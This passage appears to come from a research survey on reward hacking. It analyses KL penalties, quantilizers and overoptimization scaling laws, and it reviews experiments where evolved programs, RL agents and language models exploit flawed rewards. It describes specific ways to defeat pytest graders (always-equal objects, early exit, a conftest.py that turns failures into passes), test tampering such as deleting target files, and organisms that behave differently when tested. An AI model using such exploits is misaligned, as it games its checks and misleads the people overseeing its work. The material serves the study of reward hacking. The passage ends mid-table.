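| Honest solutions before training | Honest solutions at the optimum | Exploits at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
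| 1% | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| 0.01% | 8.7% | 87.3% |

On the hardest tasks, the policy cheats because it can rarely earn the reward any other way. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that hacking became common only on hard problems. However, the formula treats each task separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Cheating reinforced on hard tasks could therefore spread to easy ones, which the formula can't capture.

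A small difference in reward can outweigh the prior. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two competing responses, one with a reward of 0.75 and a prior probability of about 1.7 percent, the other with a reward of 1 and a prior probability of about 0.26 percent. The formula predicts that the optimal policy switches to the rarer response when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10. The same could happen with tests that give partial credit. Suppose an honest program passes nine of ten tests and an exploit passes all ten. The extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the exploit's odds by only 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$.

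GX-Chen and colleagues regard the preference for common solutions as a defect because it makes trained models' responses less varied. They adjust the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold ends up equally likely. This makes rare honest solutions more likely, but it does the same for rare exploits that reach the threshold. If the tests are flawed, the method would remove the advantage that honest solutions get from being more common.

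Real training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the optimal policy exactly, a small $\beta$ drives it towards a handful of successful outputs, since a network can easily learn to repeat a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes towards collapse by itself, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. Training that should end with equal shares of cheating and honest work could therefore end with nearly all of one or the other. The prior ratio is a better guide to which responses have an advantage than to their final shares.

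### Rewards with no ceiling

The calculations so far assume the exploit earns at most 1. If a reward has no upper limit, an exploit can earn enough to make up for any prior. At $\beta = 0.1$, an exploit with a prior probability of one in a billion reaches even odds once its advantage is about 2.07. At an advantage of 3, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in its favor.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail more completely. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how often the starting policy produces very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.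 If the errors cause the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such policies is no better than the starting policy's.

For example, suppose the old policy's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that rewards above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A new policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses raises the average reward by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.00015, because the two behave alike almost all the time. Producing even larger rewards proportionally less often makes the divergence smaller without reducing the gain.

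If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best of these strings in 1 percent of its responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Its KL divergence would be 13.35, because the original language model would almost never write such a string.

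Independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. It also fails for exploits in code, because a program that stores the expected answers has a large error precisely when it does the task badly. Light tails alone therefore don't make a reward safe.

Kwa and colleagues note that the heavy-tail theorem does not hold for bounded rewards, so it does not apply to tests that score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It matters more for open-ended scores such as trading profit, where they warn that capping the reward would make the agent ignore large gains and losses. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist near the starting point. In the example above, a run would have to sample a one-in-a-trillion response before training could reinforce it, so the limit on search still applies even when the penalty fails.

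### Limiting the change directly

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizing the reward. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

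If the base distribution gives action $a$ the probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer gives it at most $D(a)/q$, however high its reward. Multiplying this bound by each action's cost and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This is ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent, and a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1 percent. The designers don't need to know which actions are costly, provided that no cost is negative. Picking the best of $n$ samples has a similar limit. An exploit must appear among the samples to be picked, so it is at most $n$ times as likely to be picked as it is to appear in a single sample.

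With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer can use the exploit in at most one in ten million responses if its base distribution is the uninformed model, and in at most 10 percent if it is the informed model. If a base model already used the exploit in 1 percent of responses, the quantilizer could use it in every response without violating its guarantee.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of true reward. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the base distribution's actions by at most $k$ on average. Then

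$$\text{true reward} \ge \text{proxy reward} - \frac{k}{q},$$

where both rewards are the quantilizer's averages. If the only flaw is an exploit that earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, $k$ is the rate at which the base distribution uses it. At $q = 0.01$, the possible loss is 0.1 for a rate of one in a thousand and 1 for a rate of one in a hundred, at which point the guarantee is worthless. Known exploits thus weaken the bound through the base distribution, much as they weakened the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues through the reference policy.

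Carey's proofs show that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without one, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. His experiments used three simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on human play achieved higher true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey suggests that errors came from learning from a sample of human play and from only approximating the policy that the theory describes.

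MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit applies to each choice, so it compounds over a sequence. If an exploit takes three actions and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses each one separately, the sequence can become a thousand times as likely as under the prior. A language model that writes thousands of tokens would need a limit on the complete response, because a limit on each token would allow almost anything.

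### Partial steps and changing probabilities

The sampling formula treats $p$ as constant, but training changes it from the first update. Once training reinforces a first use, later uses come sooner than the formula predicts. The probability can also drift before any rollout uses the exploit. When Clay and colleagues gave Olmo language models random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, the models' outputs became more spread out and their abilities eventually collapsed. On 100 mathematics prompts, the outputs became slightly more concentrated. Such changes could make an unused exploit more or less likely, depending on the tasks.

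A more serious problem for the formula is that some exploits can be built up in stages. Suppose the uninformed model's exploit consists of three unusual moves, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so that the full sequence has a probability of one in a billion. If only the complete exploit earns a reward, the model needs about a billion attempts on average to find it. If each move earns a partial reward and becomes routine before the model finds the next, it needs about 3,000 attempts, well within a run of 51,200, plus the time to reinforce each move. The boat in CoastRunners could build up its loop in the same way.

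Clay and colleagues found that partial rewards helped in both of their tasks. When they rewarded closeness to the film quotation, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, while the all-or-nothing reward raised it to only 10 percent. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that began at about 4 percent reached 10 percent when they rewarded only the right answer and 92 percent when they gave credit for intermediate steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the original model almost never shows.

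Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because a behaviour that appears in 0.5 or 4 percent of responses is already common enough to sample. In a harder version of the mathematics task, they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, which brought its success rate to 0.00 percent. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model never reached the correct answer. Partial rewards can evidently move a policy towards a behaviour it does not yet produce, but the policy does not always learn to produce it.

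Rewarding a model for each test case passed can lead it to an exploit in the same way. A program that stores one expected answer may score slightly higher than one that stores none, and storing two may raise the score again, so a model could arrive at a complete lookup table without having read about one.

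## What searchers without prior knowledge find

A search that starts with no knowledge can still reach an exploit if the exploit is common among the things it tries, or if each step towards it raises the score a little. Many of the recorded cases come from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random and breeds from the ones that score best. The fitness function, which assigns the scores, is the proxy reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from this field. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compiled a list of such cases that also covers reinforcement learning.

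### How five searches reached an exploit

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. The search could change both the body and the network, and it had no information about how animals walk. Fitness was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. A slightly taller body falls a little faster, so the search could probably reach this exploit through small changes that each raised fitness.

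Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump. When he rewarded the height of the centre of gravity, some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started lowest. This produced creatures shaped like a head on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

The second case comes from a 1997 university class whose students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that encoded its moves with exponential units, so it could easily choose a square extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The search could find this strategy without any concept of memory because distant moves won games.

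GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving the code of a broken program. In one experiment, fitness measured how closely a program's output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores at once. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every candidate when the files were missing. The search tampered with its reward even though it has no representation of what a test is. It did start from a program written by people, which gave it an advantage over a policy that writes random characters.

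Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, from evolving faster replication. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Certain tasks sped up replication, and after Ofria randomized the inputs, organisms evolved that performed these tasks only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. The filter removed only the faster replicators that the test detected, so it favored organisms whose extra speed did not show up there.

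The last case is the Atari game Q\*bert. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes training a network with 1.7 million weights, initially random, to choose joystick moves from the screen alone. At each update, the algorithm played a game with each of 798 randomly altered copies of the network, then moved the network's weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. One run found a bug. After the agent finished the first level in a certain way, the game failed to advance, the platforms blinked, and the agent earned nearly a million points by jumping around, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

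Another Q\*bert policy lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Lehman and colleagues say the game did not count this as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who ran the experiment, say the agent lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain another.

### Common, or reachable by small steps?

Most of these cases fit the idea that uninformed searches find exploits that are common or that they can approach gradually. The distant move was common because of how the network encoded moves. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect scores came almost immediately. Enormous braking forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, which then sometimes recorded a force of zero. Any controller that braked hard enough could have triggered this, so the exploit was probably common too.

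Random search favours behaviours that many different settings can produce. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw this with two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers with small, balanced corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun towards the light. The researchers concluded that spinning occupied an "extremely large" part of the space of possible designs, and the textbook solution a tiny part. Spinning was a legitimate solution, not a case of reward hacking. But Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and simpler behaviours are likely to be more common.

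The Q\*bert bug fits this pattern less well. Finishing the first level earns points, so part of the route was rewarded, but the sequence that freezes the game has no obvious partial version. After the equivalent of one hour of training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, one averaged about 263,000, but even that network scored poorly in 22 of 30 replays that differed only in how the game began. That run seems to have found a rare exploit by chance because it tried a very large number of variants. The deleted target files are also hard to classify, because the perfect scores came suddenly but a single destructive command may have been enough to produce them.

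Evolution can also pass through changes that lower the score. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied populations of digital organisms, about half of which evolved a function for testing whether two numbers are equal, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In several of these populations, some of the mutations leading to the function were harmful, and two such mutations halved the organism's fitness before a later one completed the function. The function was a real ability, not an exploit, but a search could pass through a similar drop in score to reach an exploit. Small rewarded steps therefore make an exploit easier to find but aren't strictly necessary.

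### What the catalogues leave out

None of this shows how often uninformed searches find exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The other list, introduced in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes only behaviours that are clearly hacks and not merely poor solutions. Neither list records the cases where a search optimized a flawed reward without harm, so the lists can't provide a rate of exploits per attempt.

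The lists also favour exploits that were easy to notice. Krcah looked more closely because his creatures' jumping scores had improved nearly tenfold, and Feldt because his controllers were suspiciously good. An exploit that raised a score by 5 percent might have been mistaken for progress. Even a person who is watching can mistake some exploits for success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that human evaluators believed it was grasping the object. Researchers who do notice an exploit often fix the bug and leave it out of the paper because it is irrelevant to their research question.

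### Ignorance does not make a reward safe

The catalogues contain dozens of clear counterexamples to the strong form of the claim, that a flawed reward is safe as long as the optimizer does not already know its exploits. Some involve software tests, the kind of reward where prior knowledge seems to matter most. In another GenProg experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

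Prior knowledge still affects which exploits an optimizer is likely to find. Random edits can easily break a program so that it returns an empty list. They are much less likely to produce the equality-check trick in Python if the optimizer doesn't already know it, because several pieces would have to be in place before any of them earned a reward.

As in the boat race, learning from people first could also make some exploits harder to find. After people had played Q\*bert for decades, its original developers still did not know about the million-point bug. People could not have written about a bug they did not know existed, and a policy that began by imitating them would probably have moved on to the second level. The random network did not start with that behavior. A reward that an informed optimizer does not hack may therefore still contain flaws that an uninformed one would find.

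### More capable agents and the same flawed reward

The catalogues describe separate incidents in which the reward, the task and the searcher all differ. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made a more systematic comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with nine flawed proxy rewards in total, trained agents of differing capability on each proxy, and measured the true reward separately. In the traffic environment, the agent controls some of the cars on a road network. In the COVID environment, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules in a simulated city. The other two are the Atari shooting game Riverraid and a simulation in which the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient.

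Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The table shows the results as the agents' networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
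| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

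Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The clearest failure occurred in a traffic environment where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway with little disruption, but networks above a certain size stopped their own cars on the on-ramp and blocked it. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, meaning a threshold of capability at which behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. Laidlaw and colleagues later reported the same blocked on-ramp.

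They also varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards first rose together. With further training, the true reward fell. This proxy had caused no such problem when only network size varied.
- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
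- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID task, they tested more of the population for infection, which gave the agent better information. The proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

Not all five failures are clearly reward hacking. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They count as worse only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting before the public sees a crisis. Similarly, the larger glucose policies reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. The traffic failures are more convincing examples because leaving commuters stuck on a ramp plainly defeats the purpose of managing traffic.

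Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward along with the proxy. In the version of Riverraid with a penalty for shooting, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and improved on both. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward.

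An abrupt change is hard to predict from smaller models. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the main detectors they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

These experiments vary the optimizer's capability but not its prior knowledge. The larger networks had not been trained on text about traffic or on examples of other agents cheating. They could represent more complicated policies or learn them more easily, but the experiments do not establish which difference mattered at the threshold. They do establish that a proxy that is harmless with one optimizer can be harmful with another, even when neither starts with knowledge of an exploit.

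### Over-optimizing a learned reward

In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found almost no effect of policy size in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examined reward models trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, served as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies.

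The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ samples and the second is for reinforcement learning. In each, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later damage, and their values differ between the two methods. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. For instance, if the gold reward peaked at the best of 100 samples, it would return to its starting level at the best of about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

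Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

Gao and colleagues also optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. They had thought it might over-optimize much sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. Drawing on the Bayesian view of Korbak and colleagues, they suggest one possible explanation is that a larger model may start out imitating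 the human examples it was fine-tuned on more accurately, without being any better at finding the proxy's errors.

### Why the two results differ

The simplest difference between the two studies is the range of sizes they tested. Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differed in size by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues covered a factor of at least 100. A threshold could easily lie outside the smaller range, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a trend by testing only two sizes.

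Pan and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, however far each had moved, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal distances from their starting points. Two policies can be equally damaged at the same distance even if one gets there sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of training steps.

The flaws were probably of different kinds. Blocking the ramp is a single strategy that increases reward once an agent can carry it out, so a sudden change is unsurprising. A learned reward model tends to have many smaller errors, such as scoring long answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing. A policy can exploit these a little at a time, which would produce a smooth decline.

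Prior knowledge may also help explain the difference. The traffic agents started from random networks, while both language models had already learned from a large amount of text and from human examples. The larger one presumably knew more, but no text described the errors of a newly trained reward model, so the extra knowledge was of little use. This would agree with Wolpert and Macready's point that structure helps a search only if the search reflects it. It remains a conjecture, because Gao and colleagues did not vary the models' knowledge separately from their size.

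Both studies predate today's coding models, which rewrite tests and scoring functions. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. The smooth curves from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what current coding models will do.

### Later tests of the 2022 results

Several later papers confirm the general pattern for learned rewards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that larger reward models do better when researchers repeatedly retrain the reward and the policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same decline under best-of-$n$ sampling, and a more pronounced one when the proxy has less training data or noisier labels. In some cases, the true reward stagnated or fell, then suddenly rose at large sample counts, which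 the simple formula for best-of-$n$ does not allow.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the relationship with data that Gao and colleagues could not pin down. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Past a certain point, moving further from the starting policy cannot help because the data contain too little information about which responses are better. Ten times as many comparisons raise that point by only about 2.3, roughly the extra divergence from choosing among ten times as many samples. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on $M$ explained at least 97 percent of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise. All the responses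 came from one fixed language model, so these experiments do not test policy size.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did vary model size, and their results qualify the earlier finding. They trained story-writing models (the policies) of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge. A separate, larger judge provided the gold score. When the training judge reasoned in writing before each verdict, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold score near the end of about 460 recorded steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the training judge gave only its verdict, larger policies reached higher scores, and the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450.

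Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may therefore exploit some judges sooner, though they do not claim to have found the mechanism. They counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The gold score is also an imperfect measure of good writing. In one run with a high gold score, 94 percent of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

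*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar abrupt transition in language models, a size threshold for hacking in one environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed a measurable ability to reason about the evaluator and its flaws. Comparing models by size doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of being able to use it, because larger pretrained models usually have more of both.

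## Experiments that add knowledge of exploits and keep the reward fixed

An experimenter can separate the effect of knowledge from that of model size by teaching one copy of a model about an exploit, leaving another copy alone, and training both on the same tasks with the same flawed reward. Researchers have added this knowledge by training models on documents that describe exploits, describing the exploits in the prompt, and including examples of cheating in the training data. Each method changes more than knowledge. Documents can alter what a model treats as normal, descriptions in the prompt bring up cheating at every attempt, and examples give the model practice at cheating.

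### How documents implant a fact

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented articles, papers and posts that treat some claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks or news articles, comes up with ideas for each kind, then writes, critiques and revises the documents. The researchers put a tag at the start of each one, mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the target model to predict the text, much as in pretraining. Without the tags and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

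Their tests used 24 false claims, including one that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used the claim in such tasks whether they had learned it from documents or only read it in their prompt. When the researchers challenged the claim, a model usually kept a belief from documents even after four rounds of argument with a second model, but it often abandoned one that came from the prompt. Documents were less effective at teaching claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

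Knowledge of an exploit should be easier to implant than most of these claims, because a description of a working exploit is true. It is harder to know whether the model will recall the exploit while solving a programming problem that doesn't mention it.

### Documents and hints on the same coding tasks

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested documents and hints on competitive programming problems. The tests ran in pytest, a testing tool for Python, and three exploits could defeat them:

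- **Always-equal object.** The program uses the equality-check trick described earlier.
- **Early exit.** The program ends the process with a success code before pytest checks any answer.
- **Configuration file.** The program comes with a file called conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically and which can make failed tests appear as passes.

Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as writing in the required format. The researchers left out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first try, so reward was fairly hard to earn honestly.

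The researchers used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. In the document runs, each model trained on the 70,000 invented documents, then on ordinary instruction-following examples, and finally with reinforcement learning, using a prompt that did not mention the exploits. In the hint runs, the models had not seen the documents, but the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them. Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers also ran a combination of documents and hints.

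| Model | Documents only | Hints only | Documents and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Learned to hack | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Olmo 32B | Learned to hack | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Did not | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Did not | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

With documents only, both runs of each model gave the same result. With hints only, the models learned to hack under most of the three KL penalty strengths tested.

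The models learned about the exploits from the documents. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking before reinforcement learning, the document-trained models mentioned the specific exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, and the original models 0 to 7 percent. On coding tasks with no description in the prompt, the document-trained models used the exploits extremely rarely and the original models never did. This difference can matter a great deal in a long training run, even though it looks negligible in an evaluation.

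The GPT-OSS results show that knowing an exploit does not guarantee learning to use it. These models could carry out the exploits, since they did so when the prompt described them. The runs with documents alone and the runs with documents and hints differed only in the prompt, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But the hints both reminded the model of the exploits at every attempt and suggested that this environment might be vulnerable, and either could have made the difference.

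The reason Olmo and GPT-OSS responded differently to the documents is less clear. The Olmo models read them before any assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models read them after completing all of OpenAI's. That training may have made the GPT-OSS models less prone to cheating. The GPT-OSS models may also have solved more of the problems honestly, which would have left less to gain from an exploit.

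The content of the hint also affected how consistently Olmo 32B learned to hack. The researchers tried hints ranging from subtle suggestions to complete code, and detailed descriptions in English led to hacking most consistently, even though complete code gave more information about the exploit. In another test, they gave Olmo 7B the same hints with six different endings, some encouraging hacking and others discouraging it. The model learned to hack with all six, and it did so soonest when the prompt asked it to hack.

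As a control, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the exploits disabled. This does not test the effect of knowledge, because it changes the reward and leaves the model's knowledge the same. They report no run in which the exploits worked and the model had neither documents nor hints. So their results show that Olmo models can learn to hack after reading about exploits, but they do not show that the same models would have failed to find the exploits without the documents.

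### When the documents call hacking wrong

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports the same result with documents in four other models. The team trained two Qwen coding models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma-3-12B, and Llama-3.1-8B, and used the same three exploits on 1,461 hard programming problems.

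Their documents came from seven statements. Six described exploits or shortcuts as misaligned behaviour, and the other said that developers worry about reward hacking. For each statement, a language model proposed 50 kinds of document and ten ideas for each kind, then wrote documents from those ideas in 20 rounds. Filtering left 49,152 documents. The models next trained on 50,000 ordinary conversations, from which the team had removed any that mentioned the exploits. The prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention the exploits either.

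To count hacks, the team wrote a second, stricter checker that blocked all three exploits by calling each program directly and comparing its answers as text. A program counted as a confirmed hack if it contained a recognizable exploit, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. The team inspected 400 of these programs, and all were hacks.

All four models learned to hack. Gemma and Llama mostly used the early exit, and the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file. The smaller Qwen model adopted the early exit later and used it less often. Because all four had read about the same exploits, the documents alone did not determine which one a model used. The model's existing coding habits or its ability to write a working configuration file may have mattered.

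These results make it unlikely that documents lead to hacking only by presenting it as acceptable. They don't remove the problem entirely, because a document can describe a behaviour as wrong and still give the impression that AI models often do it. News reports about cheating in exams can likewise make it seem common even when they condemn it.

The study also contains an indirect control. To test whether hacks spread when one coding agent sees another's work, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained some versions of the larger Qwen model and Gemma with reinforcement learning but no documents, and others with documents but no reinforcement learning. Both kinds rarely passed the ordinary tests, so the team gave them extra attempts to collect enough passing programs. It then showed these programs to 14 other models as examples of successful solutions to different problems.

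| Training of the agent that wrote the examples | Highest rate of confirmed hacks in any model that saw them |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% |
| Documents only | 2.1% |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning | 84.9% |

An agent that had learned to hack would have passed the tests easily, and at least some of the other models would probably have copied the exploit from its programs. So these two models seem not to have found the three exploits through reinforcement learning alone within the same training budget. This evidence is useful because it is close to the comparison missing from the British study, but it comes from the number of passing programs and what other models copied, not from a direct count of hacks during training.

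### When the prompt forbids the exploit it describes

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also tested hints without documents, describing the three exploits in the prompt and adding one of five framings. One asked the model to hack, one said passing the grading script was its only goal, and one was neutral. Another said hacks were undesirable and told the model to solve problems normally. The last said only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use hacks.

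All four models learned to hack under all five framings. Their pass rate on the ordinary tests rose while their pass rate on the strict tests stayed near zero, so almost every apparent success was a hack. The two framings that discouraged hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly. A developer who lists known exploits to forbid them may therefore make hacking more likely than by leaving them out of the prompt. The study does not test this directly, because every prompt in this part described the exploits.

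The strength of hints and documents is also hard to compare within the study because their training runs were set up differently. The hint runs began from the released instruction-following models, had no KL penalty and used 16 attempts per problem. The document runs began from earlier checkpoints, had a small KL penalty and used 32 attempts.

In a separate test, the team asked the smaller Qwen model multiple-choice questions about the exploits before reinforcement learning and without any invented documents. One question asked whether ending the process at the start of a solution is a reward hack or a safeguard against hacking. The model already recognized the exploits as hacks. The test was easy because the answer options explained how each trick works, but the result means that the exploits were not entirely new to the model. It probably lacked any tendency to think of them while writing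 a solution. Hints solve that problem by telling the model about the exploit directly, and documents may solve it less reliably by making the exploit easier to recall.

After training with the harshest framing, the model still recognized the exploits, but training had changed how it applied that knowledge to its own behaviour. When the team asked about a case in which the model itself was considering an early exit, it more often described the exit as a way to prevent hacking.

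### Changing expectations without explaining an exploit

Documents can also affect hacking when they contain no examples of it. In 2025, for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of documents about the company's model, Claude. In one set, Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable. In the other, Claude never hacks and the environments are secure. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, and words related to it are about equally common in both.

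The team trained models on one set or the other and compared them with models that had seen neither. Most of the tests were office-style tasks where the model could cut corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. A classifier judged whether the model had, for example, exaggerated the phone's features. In another test, the model saw the code that would grade its Python program, including comments that pointed out a weakness. The table gives the share of responses that hacked or tried to hack.

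| Test | No documents | Claude hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
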